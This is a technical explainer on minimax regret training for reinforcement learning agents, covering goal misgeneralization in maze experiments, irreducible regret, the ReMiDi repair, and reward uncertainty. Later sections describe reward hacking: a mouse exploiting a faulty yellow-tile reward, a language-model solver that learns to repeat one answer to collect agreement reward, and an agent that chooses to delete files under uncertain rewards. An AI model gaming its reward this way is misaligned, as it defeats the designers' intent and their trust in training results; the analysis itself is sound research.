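All methods learned from the same number of steps in each world, but the regret-based runs took about twice as long because they also played levels to estimate the agent's regret, without learning from them. On one graphics processor, a run in the cheese worlds took about 80 minutes with regret-based training and 40 with domain randomisation. In Keys and Chests, the times were about 110 and 60 minutes.

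The researchers continued domain randomisation in Cheese on a Dish for 1.5 billion steps to see whether longer training would close the gap. When one maze in a thousand was distinguishing, the mice gradually stopped pursuing the dish. This fits the first theorem, since longer training should bring the average closer to the best possible. The rarer distinguishing mazes were, the less the extra training helped. Domain randomisation still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did within 200 million.

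At the speed of the shorter runs, 1.5 billion steps would take about five hours, compared with 80 minutes for a regret-based run. So the extra computation doesn't explain the advantage of regret-based training in this world. The comparison covers only one world with three seeds, and domain randomisation was already most robust in that world. The result could also differ where regret takes a lot of computation to calculate.

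### Training with no distinguishing levels

When the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, the regret-based methods in the main experiments also failed. Level replay could only reuse mazes sampled from that distribution. ACCEL's edits changed the walls and the mouse's starting square but never moved the cheese out of the corner, so they could not produce a distinguishing maze.

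Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tried other kinds of edit. In one version of ACCEL, the last edit to each maze put the cheese on a random square. With either measure of regret, this version filled its store with distinguishing mazes even though the training distribution contained none. It could also prevent the mouse from learning the wrong goal.

In another version, the last edit restored the proportions of the training distribution. If 1% of training mazes were distinguishing, 99% of the edited mazes had the cheese in the corner, even when the adversary had started from a distinguishing maze. This version did worse than the one in the main experiments, which left the cheese where it was.

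Whether the agent learns the right goal therefore depends on which levels the adversary can reach, and how easily it can make more levels that distinguish the two goals. If it can reach only levels where both goals require the same behaviour, a mouse that runs to the corner has no regret on any of them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization. An edit that moves the cheese removes the ambiguity, but the designers have to make that edit available to the adversary.

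### Training for the best worst return

A mouse that ignores the cheese earns nothing on distinguishing mazes. A maximin adversary looks for low returns, so it might seem likely to find those mazes too.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that maximin can still permit the wrong goal. A maximin policy only has to earn, on every level, at least as much as the best policy earns on the worst level. If the cheese is unreachable in one maze, that amount is zero, so every policy satisfies maximin, including one that always runs to the corner.

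Agents trained with maximin in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, using level replay and two versions of ACCEL, failed on both distinguishing and non-distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the adversary's store for most training distributions, compared with only about 18% of randomly drawn mazes with the cheese in the corner. Adversaries that selected levels for regret quickly discarded unsolvable mazes.

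The theorem and the experiment show different problems with maximin. The theorem is about a capable mouse with the wrong goal, but the mice in the experiment were not capable at all. The researchers suspect the main cause was a lack of reward. The adversary kept choosing mazes where the mouse currently earned nothing, whether or not they were solvable, so the mouse had nothing to learn from.

Removing unsolvable mazes would make maximin a much better objective in Cheese in the Corner. The best return in any remaining maze would be at least 0.88, so a maximin policy would have to reach the cheese in every one. Removing unsolvable levels would not be enough in Keys and Chests. If the mouse can reach only one chest on some level, the best return there is at most 1, and a maximin policy need not earn more than that on levels where the mouse could open three.

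The same weakness appears in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) considers a model that may face any of several reweightings of its training data. It shows that minimising the model's worst error doesn't guarantee small regret on every reweighting, but minimising its maximum regret does under suitable conditions.

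*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) suggests applying minimax regret to the reward itself. Designers may know that a proxy reward is correlated with the true one but not how strongly. Each possible strength of the correlation would be treated as a level, and an algorithm such as level replay could select the strengths at which the agent's regret is highest. The paper leaves this for future work because the calculation requires estimating how often a policy visits each situation, which is hard.

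## When the agent cannot tell its situation

The guarantee against learning the wrong goal assumes that the mouse sees the whole maze. Many agents see only part of their surroundings. If two levels look the same to the agent but call for different actions, no policy is best on both.

### Irreducible regret

Beukman and colleagues illustrate this with a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a left and a right arm. One arm contains the goal, and the agent can't see which. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and entering the wrong arm gives −1. An agent that always turns left has no regret if the goal is on the left and a regret of 2 if it is on the right. An agent that tosses a fair coin gets 0 on average, so its expected regret is 1 wherever the goal is. No policy has a smaller maximum regret, because turning left with probability q gives expected regrets of 2(1 − q) and 2q, which add up to 2,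 so at least one of them is 1 or more.

*Irreducible regret* is regret that no single policy can remove, because the agent cannot tell which level it is in. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define it as the smallest average regret that any one policy can achieve on a given distribution of levels. If the two T-mazes are equally common, irreducible regret is 1. If 90% of T-mazes have the goal on the left, it is 0.2, because an agent that always turns left has a regret of 2 in the other 10%.

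Levels that look alike do not always cause irreducible regret. According to *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026), an agent can avoid regret in a situation exactly when the same action is best in every level it might be in, ignoring levels with probability zero. For example, if two mazes differ behind a wall but stepping forward is best in both, the mouse loses nothing by not knowing which one it is in.

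### The weakened guarantee

Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to agents that can't always tell which level they are in by restricting the set of policies. An agent that can't tell two levels apart has to act the same way in both, which rules some policies out. They then measure regret on each level against the best return that any remaining policy could earn there. In a T-maze, that best return is still 1 on each level, since "always turn left" and "always turn right" both remain available.

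When the agent sees the whole level, its average regret equals its shortfall from the best possible average return. With restricted policies, the equation has another term:

average regret = shortfall from the best possible average return + irreducible regret

Suppose a policy's maximum regret is within ε of the smallest achievable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that its average return after deployment is then within ε + g of the best possible, where

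g = smallest achievable maximum regret − irreducible regret of the deployment levels

As in the fully observed case, the policy's average regret after deployment is at most ε above the smallest achievable maximum regret. Subtracting the irreducible regret of the deployment levels gives the policy's shortfall. If the agent can randomise, the smallest achievable maximum regret equals the irreducible regret of the worst distribution of levels. The shortfall is therefore at most ε plus the difference between the irreducible regret of that distribution and that of the deployment levels. When the agent sees everything, both irreducible regrets are zero, so the shortfall is at most ε.

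If the agent meets only T-mazes after deployment, half with the goal on the left and half with it on the right, g is 0 and the guarantee is as strong as before. If 90% have the goal on the left, g is 0.8. The minimax regret policy still turns left or right with equal probability and earns 0 on average, while always turning left earns 0.8. This shortfall of 0.8 is the largest the theorem allows.

A Bayesian who knew about the 90% would turn left. Beukman and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm, SAMPLR, which addresses this problem by training the agent as if the hidden features of a level occurred at their real frequencies. SAMPLR requires knowing those frequencies and assumes that the adversary gives some weight to every level that can really occur, which a regret-maximising adversary may not do.

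### Why training stalls

If the levels also include ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and missing it earns 0, the agent's regret in those mazes is at most 0.9. Every policy, however, has a maximum regret of at least 1 over the T-mazes, so the smallest achievable maximum over all levels is 1. An agent that tosses a coin in T-mazes and ignores the goal in every ordinary maze achieves this, so its policy is a minimax regret policy.

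The weakened guarantee does not help here. If the agent meets only ordinary mazes after deployment, and some policy solves them all, the irreducible regret is 0 and g is 1. The theorem then permits a shortfall of 1, which is more than the agent could lose.

A mouse with the wrong goal can also satisfy minimax regret. Suppose the ordinary mazes contain cheese, and the mouse always runs to the corner. If the training levels include T-mazes, this mouse satisfies minimax regret no matter how many ordinary mazes have the cheese elsewhere. The guarantee of success on every solvable level, which Mead and colleagues restate, doesn't apply here either, because each of the two T-mazes is solvable but no policy is certain to solve both.

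At equilibrium, the adversary picks each T-maze half the time and never picks an ordinary maze. The agent has nothing left to learn in the T-mazes and gets no practice in ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*. Designers could slow the adversary down or reward it for spreading its choices, but much of the training would still go to levels where the agent can't improve.

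### Dominated policies

An agent that tosses a coin in T-mazes and solves the ordinary mazes does as well as the goal-ignoring agent in T-mazes and better everywhere else, so its policy *weakly dominates* the other one. Manski's defence, that a unique minimax regret choice is never dominated, doesn't apply here, because many policies tie for the lowest maximum regret.

Minimax regret never prefers a dominated option to the one that dominates it, and *The Impatient May Use Limited Optimism to Minimize Regret* (2018) proves this for strategies in games. However, minimax regret can be indifferent between the two options.

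Designers could discard dominated policies before applying the rule, which would eliminate the agent that ignores the goal in ordinary mazes. This would not change the regret of any remaining policy. *Bridging Utility Maximization and Regret Minimization* (2014) shows that regrets are the same whether measured against all options or only the undominated ones.

It would not eliminate every poor policy, though. Suppose some T-mazes have red walls, and the agent wins or loses only 0.5 there. Always turning left in red T-mazes has a regret of 0 in one kind and 1 in the other, while a coin toss has a regret of 0.5 in both. Neither policy dominates the other, and neither raises the maximum regret above 1, so plain minimax regret ranks them equally. Someone who adopted minimax regret to guard against large regrets would want the coin toss.

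Maximin can also permit a pointless loss. In the forum post *subagent perfect minimax*, an agent first receives a dollar with unknown probability p, and then chooses between gaining another dollar and gaining nothing. Always taking the second dollar earns 1 + p on average, which is 1 in the worst case, p = 0. Taking it only if the first dollar did not arrive earns exactly 1 for every p. The two policies are equal under maximin because they differ only when the first dollar arrives, which cannot happen if p = 0. Minimax regret selects the first policy, since it is best for every p. The post proposes requiring every possible history to have at least an infinitesimal probability.

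### Repairing the objective in stages

Beukman and colleagues keep minimax regret as the main objective and add further stages:

1. Find an equilibrium between the agent and the adversary over all levels. In the example, the adversary picks the T-mazes worth 1, and the agent tosses a coin in them.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation it can reach on the levels the adversary picked. A situation here is everything the agent has observed and done so far.
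3. Remove those levels from the adversary's list and find an equilibrium on the rest. The agent may change only the behaviour that is not yet fixed.
4. Repeat until the adversary has used every level.

When the adversary can no longer choose the T-mazes worth 1, it can still find a regret of 0.9 in an unsolved maze and up to 1 in a red T-maze. The agent learns to turn left or right with equal probability in red T-mazes, which leaves a regret of 0.5 there. Once the adversary can't choose red T-mazes either, only ordinary mazes remain, and the agent has to solve them all.

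Each new stage leaves the regret on earlier levels unchanged and never raises the largest regret on the remaining levels, so the final policy is still a minimax regret policy.

Beukman and colleagues also prove that the agent acts consistently with a Bayesian policy. In every situation it can reach, its actions are the best ones for some beliefs about which level it is in, and those beliefs follow Bayes' rule from one observation to the next. The prior for each situation is the adversary's distribution over levels in the stage where that situation first arises. If the agent could do better under those beliefs, it could also have done better against that adversary, so the stage would not have ended in equilibrium.

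So the beliefs are worst-case priors, one for each stage, and they need not match how often each level occurs. Even if 90% of T-mazes have the goal on the left, the repaired agent still goes left or right with equal probability.

A simpler repair is to apply minimax regret afresh in every situation, but this can destroy the original guarantee. In an example from the same paper, an agent receives a signal about which of two levels it is in, and the signal is right 99% of the time. The agent then bets $100 on one of the levels. Betting with the signal earns $98 on average on either level, a regret of $2. But both levels are still possible after the signal, and a wrong bet has a regret of $200. An agent that recomputed regret after the signal would therefore toss a coin and earn nothing on average, which is a regret of $100 as judged from the start. The staged repair keeps the agent from abandoning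 its earlier plan in this way, because it never changes behaviour that matters on earlier levels.

That restriction has a cost. Suppose three levels look alike, and the agent can turn left, turn right or stay where it is.

| Action | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Right | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

On levels 1 and 2, staying has a regret of 1, the smallest achievable, and so does tossing a coin to choose between left and right. On level 3, staying has no regret and the coin toss has a regret of 0.5. If the agent happens to learn the coin toss in the first stage, the repair keeps that behaviour unchanged, and the agent must also toss a coin on level 3 because it can't tell that level from the others. So the repaired objective can still produce a dominated policy when levels look alike. The theorem about Bayesian consistency still holds, because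 the beliefs behind the coin toss assign zero probability to level 3.

Beukman and colleagues suggest that future work try a stricter rule, which breaks ties by the second-highest regret over all levels, including those the agent can't distinguish from the worst ones. An agent following that rule would stay.

### Experiments with the staged repair

An algorithm called ReMiDi implements the repair. It runs robust level replay for a fixed number of rounds, then starts a new store of levels. It rejects any level that looks to the agent exactly like one in an earlier store. A single network learns throughout, but only from the parts of each attempt that the agent could not have experienced on earlier levels.

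Beukman and colleagues began with six levels and two actions. When every level looked different, ordinary regret-based training reduced regret to zero on every level. They then paired the levels so that the two in each pair looked the same. Given the rewards they used, the smallest achievable maximum regret was 0.175 for two of the pairs and 1 for the third. Ordinary training soon sampled only the third pair and left avoidable regret on the other two. ReMiDi reached the smallest achievable maximum regret on all three.

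In another game, the agent pulled one of 64 levers. On some levels it could see which lever was correct, and a right or wrong pull earned 1 or −1. On the others it had to guess, for 10 or −10. Guessing at random has an expected regret of about 19.7, while pulling a wrong lever when the correct one is visible has a regret of only 2, so an agent can make that mistake every time and still satisfy plain minimax regret. When the answer was hidden, the agents trained with ReMiDi and with level replay were both right about once in 64 tries. When it was visible, the ReMiDi agent was always right, but the level replay agent behaved almost randomly.

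The maze experiments were closer to the original example. Half of the randomly generated levels were T-mazes, and the agent saw only a 5-by-5 window. Level replay trained almost entirely on T-mazes, and its agents did poorly on standard test mazes. ReMiDi moved on to ordinary mazes after the first stage, and its agents solved more of the test mazes. In a variant, the agent was blindfolded in half of the levels. Level replay again trained mostly on these hopeless levels. Its agents still solved many test mazes, but fewer than ReMiDi's.

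The researchers also trained simulated robots to walk. Some levels disturbed the robot's movements, and in others it had to guess a hidden correct action for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The table gives returns for walking without disturbances, averaged over ten runs.

| Robot | Level replay with regret | Level replay with maximin | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | **257** |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | **321** |
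| Hopper | 67 | 86 | **193** |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | **344** |

Beukman and colleagues designed all these tasks to contain irreducible regret. They acknowledge that irreducible regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy could do well on every level and partly because existing methods measure regret imperfectly. In the cheese experiments, mice learned the right goal more reliably when the adversary used exact regrets, but better estimates would also make stalling more likely wherever some regret is irreducible.

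ReMiDi requires determining whether a situation could have arisen on earlier levels. The researchers could compute this because their environments were deterministic. The full procedure may also need as many stages as there are levels, although they used only two or four.

### Iterated minimax regret

Statisticians had considered repeated use of the rule much earlier. *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (Nordbrock, 1974) lists eight properties that a rule for choosing statistical procedures should have, and notes that none of the common rules has them all. Iterated minimax regret has all eight under certain conditions on the decision problem, and Nordbrock gives examples showing that these conditions are necessary.

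*Iterated Regret Minimization* (Halpern and Pass, 2008) applies the idea to games. Each round keeps only the options with the smallest maximum regret, and the next round recomputes regret using those options alone. The paper's main example is the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two travellers with identical damaged suitcases each claim between $2 and $100. Both receive the lower claim, but if the claims differ, whoever claimed less gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim $2. Regret minimisation keeps the claims from $96 to $100 in the first round, each with a maximum regret of $3, and only $97 in the second. When members of the Game Theory Society submitted strategies for this game, $97 earned the most on average.

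Iteration also solves the T-maze problem. Every policy that survives the first round tosses a coin in the T-mazes worth 1, so none has regret there relative to the other survivors. The next round therefore depends only on the other levels. In the example with left, right and stay, the second round selects staying, which the staged repair could miss.

If there are finitely many options and states and the chooser can randomise, iteration never ends with a dominated option. Halpern and Pass prove that the process settles on a non-empty set of options that further rounds don't change. If the options in that set still had some regret relative to each other, the chooser could pick a best option from the set for each state and mix these in equal shares. In every state, at least one part of the mixture would have no regret, so the mixture's largest regret would be smaller than theirs and another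 round would remove some of them. The options in the set must therefore have no regret relative to each other, so they give identical results in every state. An option that dominated one of them would also have survived every round, but it could not give identical results.

This argument works only if the chooser can randomise. In Gustafsson's example with options J, K and L, each option has a largest regret of 1, although L dominates J. Without randomising, the first round removes nothing, so J is never removed.

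### Whether the repair removes dependence on the option set

The staged repair and iteration both choose among policies that tie for the smallest maximum regret. If only one policy has the smallest maximum regret, both select it, and an option that nobody takes can still determine which policy that is.

Suppose two mazes look the same to an agent at a fork. Turning left earns 0.8 in maze 1 and nothing in maze 2, and turning right does the reverse. Under the minimax regret policy, the agent tosses a fair coin to choose a direction, so its regret is 0.4 in each maze. The designers then enable the agent to jump over a ditch, which earns 1 in maze 1 and −0.5 in maze 2.

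| Action | Maze 1 | Maze 2 | Probability without jumping | Probability with jumping available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8 | 0 | 50% | 62.5% |
| Right | 0 | 0.8 | 50% | 37.5% |
| Jump | 1 | −0.5 | – | 0% |

The best possible return in maze 1 rises from 0.8 to 1, so the agent turns left more often to keep the two regrets equal, now at 0.5, but it never jumps. Its average return in maze 2 falls from 0.4 to 0.3, although the best return there has not changed. The minimax regret policy is unique in both cases, so neither repair changes anything. Under expected-value training with fixed probabilities for the two mazes, the ability to jump could not affect the choice between left and right.

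Adding policies can lower the return on any level by at most the new minimax regret. This is because the old policy's return cannot exceed the best return available after the addition, and the new policy falls short of that best return by at most the new minimax regret. The loss is therefore tiny if one policy is nearly best on every level, but the bound is too loose to be useful if some levels have a large irreducible regret.

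### Networks too small to be good everywhere

The theorem about restricted policies holds whatever the reason for the restriction, so it also covers an agent that sees the whole maze but whose network is too small to act well in every maze.

Suppose a small network can learn to be mouse F or mouse G. A larger network could also learn to be mouse H, which is excellent when the cheese is in the corner and poor otherwise. For simplicity, each kind of maze counts as one level.

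| Mouse | Return, cheese in the corner | Return, cheese elsewhere | Largest regret without H | Largest regret with H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | **0.25** |
| G | 0.6 | 0.75 | **0.2** | 0.35 |
| H | 0.95 | 0.3 | – | 0.45 |

With the small network, minimax regret selects G. With the larger network, it selects F, whose return is 0.25 lower when the cheese is elsewhere, and those are the levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. If the program measures regret against the best return so far, a single run that earns 0.95 with the cheese in the corner has the same effect, even without a larger network.

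Designers could instead measure regret against the best return any policy could earn, including policies the network cannot learn. If that return is 1 for both kinds of maze, the largest regrets are 0.5 for F, 0.4 for G and 0.7 for H, so the rule selects G with either network. A new action such as jumping could still change the result, because it can raise the best possible return.

However, this fixed standard makes stalling more likely. Suppose the network can never earn more than 0.2 on a difficult level where a perfect policy would earn 1. Once the agent earns 0.2 there, its regret relative to the best the network can do is zero, but its regret relative to the perfect policy stays at 0.8 or more. If regret is measured against the perfect policy, the adversary may keep choosing that level while the agent neglects others where it could improve.

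## What regret training assumes about the reward and the training levels

Designers calculate regret with the reward function they wrote, so the guarantee against learning the wrong goal depends on that function. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the function is reliable on distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong in such unusual cases.

### When the reward is wrong on a rare level

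Suppose that in one maze out of a thousand, a programming error gives the mouse reward every time it steps on a yellow tile. The mouse can get a total reward of 5 in this maze by stepping on and off the tile, but only 0.9 by going to the cheese. A mouse that goes to the cheese therefore has a regret of 4.1 under the reward as written, whereas its regret in a normal maze can never exceed 1. Once the program has found a way to get 5, the adversary will keep choosing the faulty maze until the mouse learns to exploit the tile.

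With domain randomisation, ignoring the tile lowers the mouse's average return by only 0.0041 per maze, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may never teach it the trick. Expected-value training gives little weight to this rare shortfall, just as it did when the mouse ran to the corner.

If the mouse sees the whole maze, it can exploit the yellow tile where doing so earns reward and still go to the cheese everywhere else. The guarantee then holds on every level where the reward is right. But levels with a faulty reward may be more common after deployment, and a network trained mostly on them may start looking for yellow tiles in other mazes too.

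The adversary favors errors that make one policy seem much better than another. It has no reason to pick a level where the program fails to register the cheese at all, because every policy earns zero there and regret is zero. Designers could find some errors by inspecting the levels the adversary picks, though they would have to tell the faulty levels from the many that are just difficult.

### The written reward as evidence

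Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. Their example is a robot whose designer expects it to meet only grass and dirt, and so gives no thought to lava. They assume that

P(written reward | true reward) is proportional to exp(β × average true return in training)

where the average is for a robot that follows the written reward, and a higher β means a more skilful designer. If training contains no lava, a true reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it approve of the same behaviour there. The written reward is then equally likely under both, so it tells the robot nothing about lava.

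The robot samples possible true rewards and plans for the worst of them. In simulated maps where 5% of the test squares were lava, it entered lava less often than a robot that optimized the written reward as given.

An adversary that generates levels will produce many that the reward's designers never considered. By this reasoning, the written reward is weak evidence of what the designers want on those levels, but regret-based training treats it as correct on all of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain on rare levels.

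### A case from language models

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) show in *Survive or Collapse* how badly training can go when a program seeks out difficult tasks without checking whether it can grade them. They trained a language model as both a proposer, which wrote short Python programs with inputs, and a solver, which predicted their outputs. The proposer received more reward when the solver was wrong more often.

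A filter accepted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter, the solver's accuracy on a separate test rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under all four reward combinations tested.

In two of these combinations, the solver earned reward for matching the program's actual output. The unfiltered training set filled up with programs whose output depended on things like random ordering or side effects, so the "correct" answer was partly accidental. In the other two, the solver earned reward when its 16 attempts at a task agreed. It learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong, and within about 200 steps it earned nearly the full reward with almost no correct answers. By then the corrupted tasks yielded more reward than the sound ones.

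The proposer searched for difficult tasks, so it resembles a maximin adversary more than a regret-maximising one. When an output is truly random, no solver can do well, so an adversary that measured regret correctly would stop choosing those tasks. But if it calculated regret from the reward for agreement, it would keep choosing them. A solver whose answers are scattered earns little under that reward, but it could earn the full reward by always repeating one answer, so its measured regret is high.

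Filtering the tasks worked better than changing the reward. Even the solver that earned reward only for agreement learned well when the filter was on. The equivalent in regret-based training would be to check the reward on each new level before storing it, but this would catch only the kinds of fault someone has thought of.

The same risk arises when the reward comes from a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes language-model training as a minimax regret game. Its method estimates regret on a prompt as the gap between the score of the model's best response and its average or worst score, then writes variations on the prompts with large gaps. The method raised one model's win rate on a benchmark from 51.6% to 60.1%.

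Ye and colleagues assume that the reward model is always right. Suppose that ten responses to a prompt all deserve 0.5, but the reward model mistakenly gives one of them 0.9. The gap between the best score and the average is then 0.36. With correct scores, the gap would be zero, so the error makes the program more likely to pick this prompt.

### Returns on different scales

Even a reward that ranks policies correctly on every level can mislead the adversary if its units vary between levels. *COvolve* (2026) notes that in environment design a level may change the reward function as well as the layout. An agent might collect coins on one level and deliver parcels on another. Comparing regret across the two levels requires deciding how many coins a parcel is worth.

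Suppose policy A earns 5 on each of two levels, and policy B earns 8 on level 1 and 1 on level 2. The table shows what happens when designers change the returns on level 1.

| Change to level 1 | A's returns | B's returns | A's largest regret | B's largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 and 5 | 8 and 1 | **3** | 4 |
| Add 100 | 105 and 5 | 108 and 1 | **3** | 4 |
| Multiply by 2 | 10 and 5 | 16 and 1 | 6 | **4** |

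As before, adding a constant changes no regret, but multiplying by more than 4/3 reverses the choice. The constant must be the same for every policy, though. Adding 0.01 to the reward for each step would favour a mouse that takes longer to reach the cheese, because the attempt ends when it gets there.

Averages depend on scale too. If both levels are equally likely, A averages 5 and B averages 4.5, but doubling the returns on level 1 changes the averages to 7.5 and 8.5. For a Bayesian, doubling a level's returns has the same effect on the choice as doubling its probability relative to the others. Minimax regret has no probabilities, so only the scale of the rewards gives one level more weight than another.

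A policy that is best on every level has zero regret however the rewards are scaled, but the scale still affects the regret of a policy that is only nearly best. Suppose the cheese gives a reward of 1 on most levels and 0.02 on some distinguishing ones. A mouse that ignores the cheese on those levels has a regret of at most 0.02 there, which a tolerance of 0.05 allows. The cheese experiments avoided this problem because the cheese always gave the same reward. In Keys and Chests, the mouse could open at most three chests on either kind of level.

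One remedy is to divide the regret on each level by the difference between the best and worst returns there. If A and B are the only policies, each then has a maximum regret of 1, so they tie. Adding a useless policy that earns −4 on level 1 and 1 on level 2 widens the range on level 1 from 3 to 12. A's regret there falls to 0.25, and A wins. If the useless policy instead earns 5 on level 1 and −5 on level 2, the range on level 2 widens from 4 to 10, and B wins. Inferior options like these don't affect ordinary minimax regret, so this remedy brings back the decoy effect.

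Wilson (2023), in *On the Variation of Max Regret*, found the same sensitivity in programs that recommend products. In one example, a company can make a product that scores 20 for reputation and earns €2 per unit, or one that scores 44 and earns €1. The program's only information about the company's weights for reputation and earnings is that they add up to 1 and that the company likes (20, €2) at least as much as (24, €1). The largest regret is 4 for the first product and 1 for the second, so the program recommends the second. If someone enters the money in cents, the largest regrets become about 19 and 100, and the program recommends the first.

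The products and the company's stated preference are the same in both cases, but weights that add up to 1 mean something different when the unit changes. Wilson proves that a change of units divides the regret in each state by its own factor, as happened to level 1 in the table. A user could reasonably choose the units in several ways, such as by the range or the standard deviation of past data. Wilson therefore calculates how much the largest regrets can vary over a range of scalings, so that the user can see whether a recommendation depends on the scaling.

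### Situations missing from the level set

The minimax regret guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose, which is why regret-based training failed when no edit could move the cheese out of the corner. Leaving out a single level can also change which policy minimax regret selects, because that choice may depend on very few levels.

Anderson and Zachary prove that when a planner must set n continuous quantities, such as the capacities of n power lines, some group of at most n + 1 scenarios determines the minimax regret choice. Deleting all the other scenarios would not change it.

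The result has three conditions. Any mixture of two permitted choices must also be permitted. If two choices keep regret below some amount in a scenario, every mixture of them must do so too. Finally, any subset of the scenarios must have a single best choice.

For example, suppose a planner must choose the capacity of one power line. Future need could be 2, 3, 4 or 9, and regret is the distance between what the planner builds and what people need. The minimax regret choice is 5.5, halfway between 2 and 9. Deleting the scenarios with 3 and 4 makes no difference, but deleting the one with 9 lowers the choice to 3. If the highest need were 20 instead of 9, the choice would be 11. A planner who considered all four needs equally likely could minimise expected regret by building anything from 3 to 4, whether the highest need was 9 or 20.

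At the best choice, every small change must increase regret in at least one of the scenarios tied for the largest regret, or the planner could do better. A single quantity can only go up or down, so two scenarios are enough to rule out both changes. With n quantities, n + 1 scenarios are enough to rule out every small change. The argument doesn't work for yes-or-no choices, where small changes are impossible. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three projects in which all five scenarios matter.

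In training, the result applies most directly to an agent that picks at random from k fixed policies. Such a mixture has k − 1 free probabilities, so under the same conditions at most k levels determine the best mixture. For a neural network with millions of weights, the limit of n + 1 levels is too large to be useful, and regret may not meet the conditions. A few levels can still dominate, as the two T-mazes did when the adversary stopped choosing ordinary mazes.

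Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners who use minimax rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities often end up relying on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. Their proposal to declare extreme scenarios less likely than central ones also helps with this problem. If each central scenario is grouped with its extreme variants, at most n + 1 groups determine the outcome, but many scenarios within those groups can affect it.

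A larger set of training levels is more likely to include one with a faulty reward or a large irreducible regret, and the adversary can select that level even if it is the only one of its kind. Designers therefore can't solve the problem just by adding every level they can generate.

### Candidate rewards as states

Designers who don't trust a single written reward can give the agent several candidates. Each candidate then serves as a state, and the adversary picks the reward instead of the level. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, choose the policy whose largest regret over the candidates is smallest.

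The agent can't see which reward is true, so much of this regret is irreducible without more information, as in a T-maze. Regan and Boutilier get that information by asking the user questions, such as whether an action in a given situation is worth at least some amount. Their program asks about the rewards that most affect the agent's policy or the adversary's. In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, it needed fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average to find a policy that was certain to be optimal. About two thirds of the original reward uncertainty remained, but it no longer affected the choice of policy.

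If the agent can't ask which reward is correct, an option it doesn't choose can still lead it to take a drastic action. Suppose an agent is clearing a company's storage. Under reward 1, the company mostly wants space, and under reward 2, it mostly wants to keep its records. The agent can compress old files (A), delete old drafts (B) or delete every old file (C).

| Option | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
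|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: compress | 5 | 5 | **3** | 7 |
| B: delete drafts | 8 | 1 | 4 | **4** |
| C: delete everything | 12 | 0 | – | 5 |

These numbers first showed how an added option can reverse a choice. Without option C, deleting everything, the agent compresses the files, which is acceptable under either reward. With C available, it deletes the drafts, because deleting everything would score very highly if reward 1 were true. Allowing random choice makes this worse, since the agent then deletes the drafts with probability 3/7 when C is unavailable and deletes everything with probability 7/12 when C is available.

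A maximin agent compresses the files in both cases. With all three options available, a Bayesian agent compresses the files if the probability of reward 1 is below 5/12 and deletes everything if it is higher. At a probability of 0.1, the Bayesian agent compresses the files, while a minimax regret agent still deletes the drafts. At 0.5, the Bayesian agent deletes everything, which is riskier than what the minimax regret agent does without randomising.

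Averaging and maximin are the two ends of a single scale, according to Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. They give each response a score of

−β × log(average of exp(−r/β))

where r is its reward under each candidate, and β here controls how much weight the low rewards receive. A very large β gives the ordinary average, and a β near zero gives the lowest reward. If eight reward models give a response 1 and two give it −1, the score is 0.6 by averaging, −1 by the worst case, and about 0.18 at β = 1.

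In the storage example, if both rewards are equally likely, this rule compresses the files when β is below about 18 and deletes everything above that. It never deletes only the drafts. Whatever the value of β, the options it doesn't choose have no effect on its choice. Hahami and colleagues think optimizing for the worst case suits a reward model that could be wrong by any amount. They warn that it discards all the information except the minimum, which could explain why it sometimes does worse than averaging when there are few reward models or they make similar mistakes.

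### Which rule is safer

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) considers an action whose benefit could be anything between a negative lower limit and a positive upper limit. It shows that an agent that minimises its maximum regret without randomising takes the action whenever the midpoint of those limits is above zero. The earlier choice of Risky over Safe is an example.

A single candidate reward that greatly exaggerates the benefit of acting can therefore make the agent act. Designers who include many candidates as a precaution may make this more likely, because for almost any drastic action there is some conceivable reward that strongly favours it.

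Maximin has the opposite problem, since almost any useful action also scores badly under some conceivable reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava if neither had appeared in training.

They also found that maximin needs a reference point, because adding a constant to one candidate reward can change which action maximin chooses. If every result under reward 2 were 10 higher, maximin would delete everything. One solution is to give doing nothing a value of zero under every candidate. Maximin then never takes an action that some candidate rates as worse than doing nothing. Minimax regret doesn't need a reference point, but it needs a common unit for the candidate rewards, for the same reason it needs one for levels.

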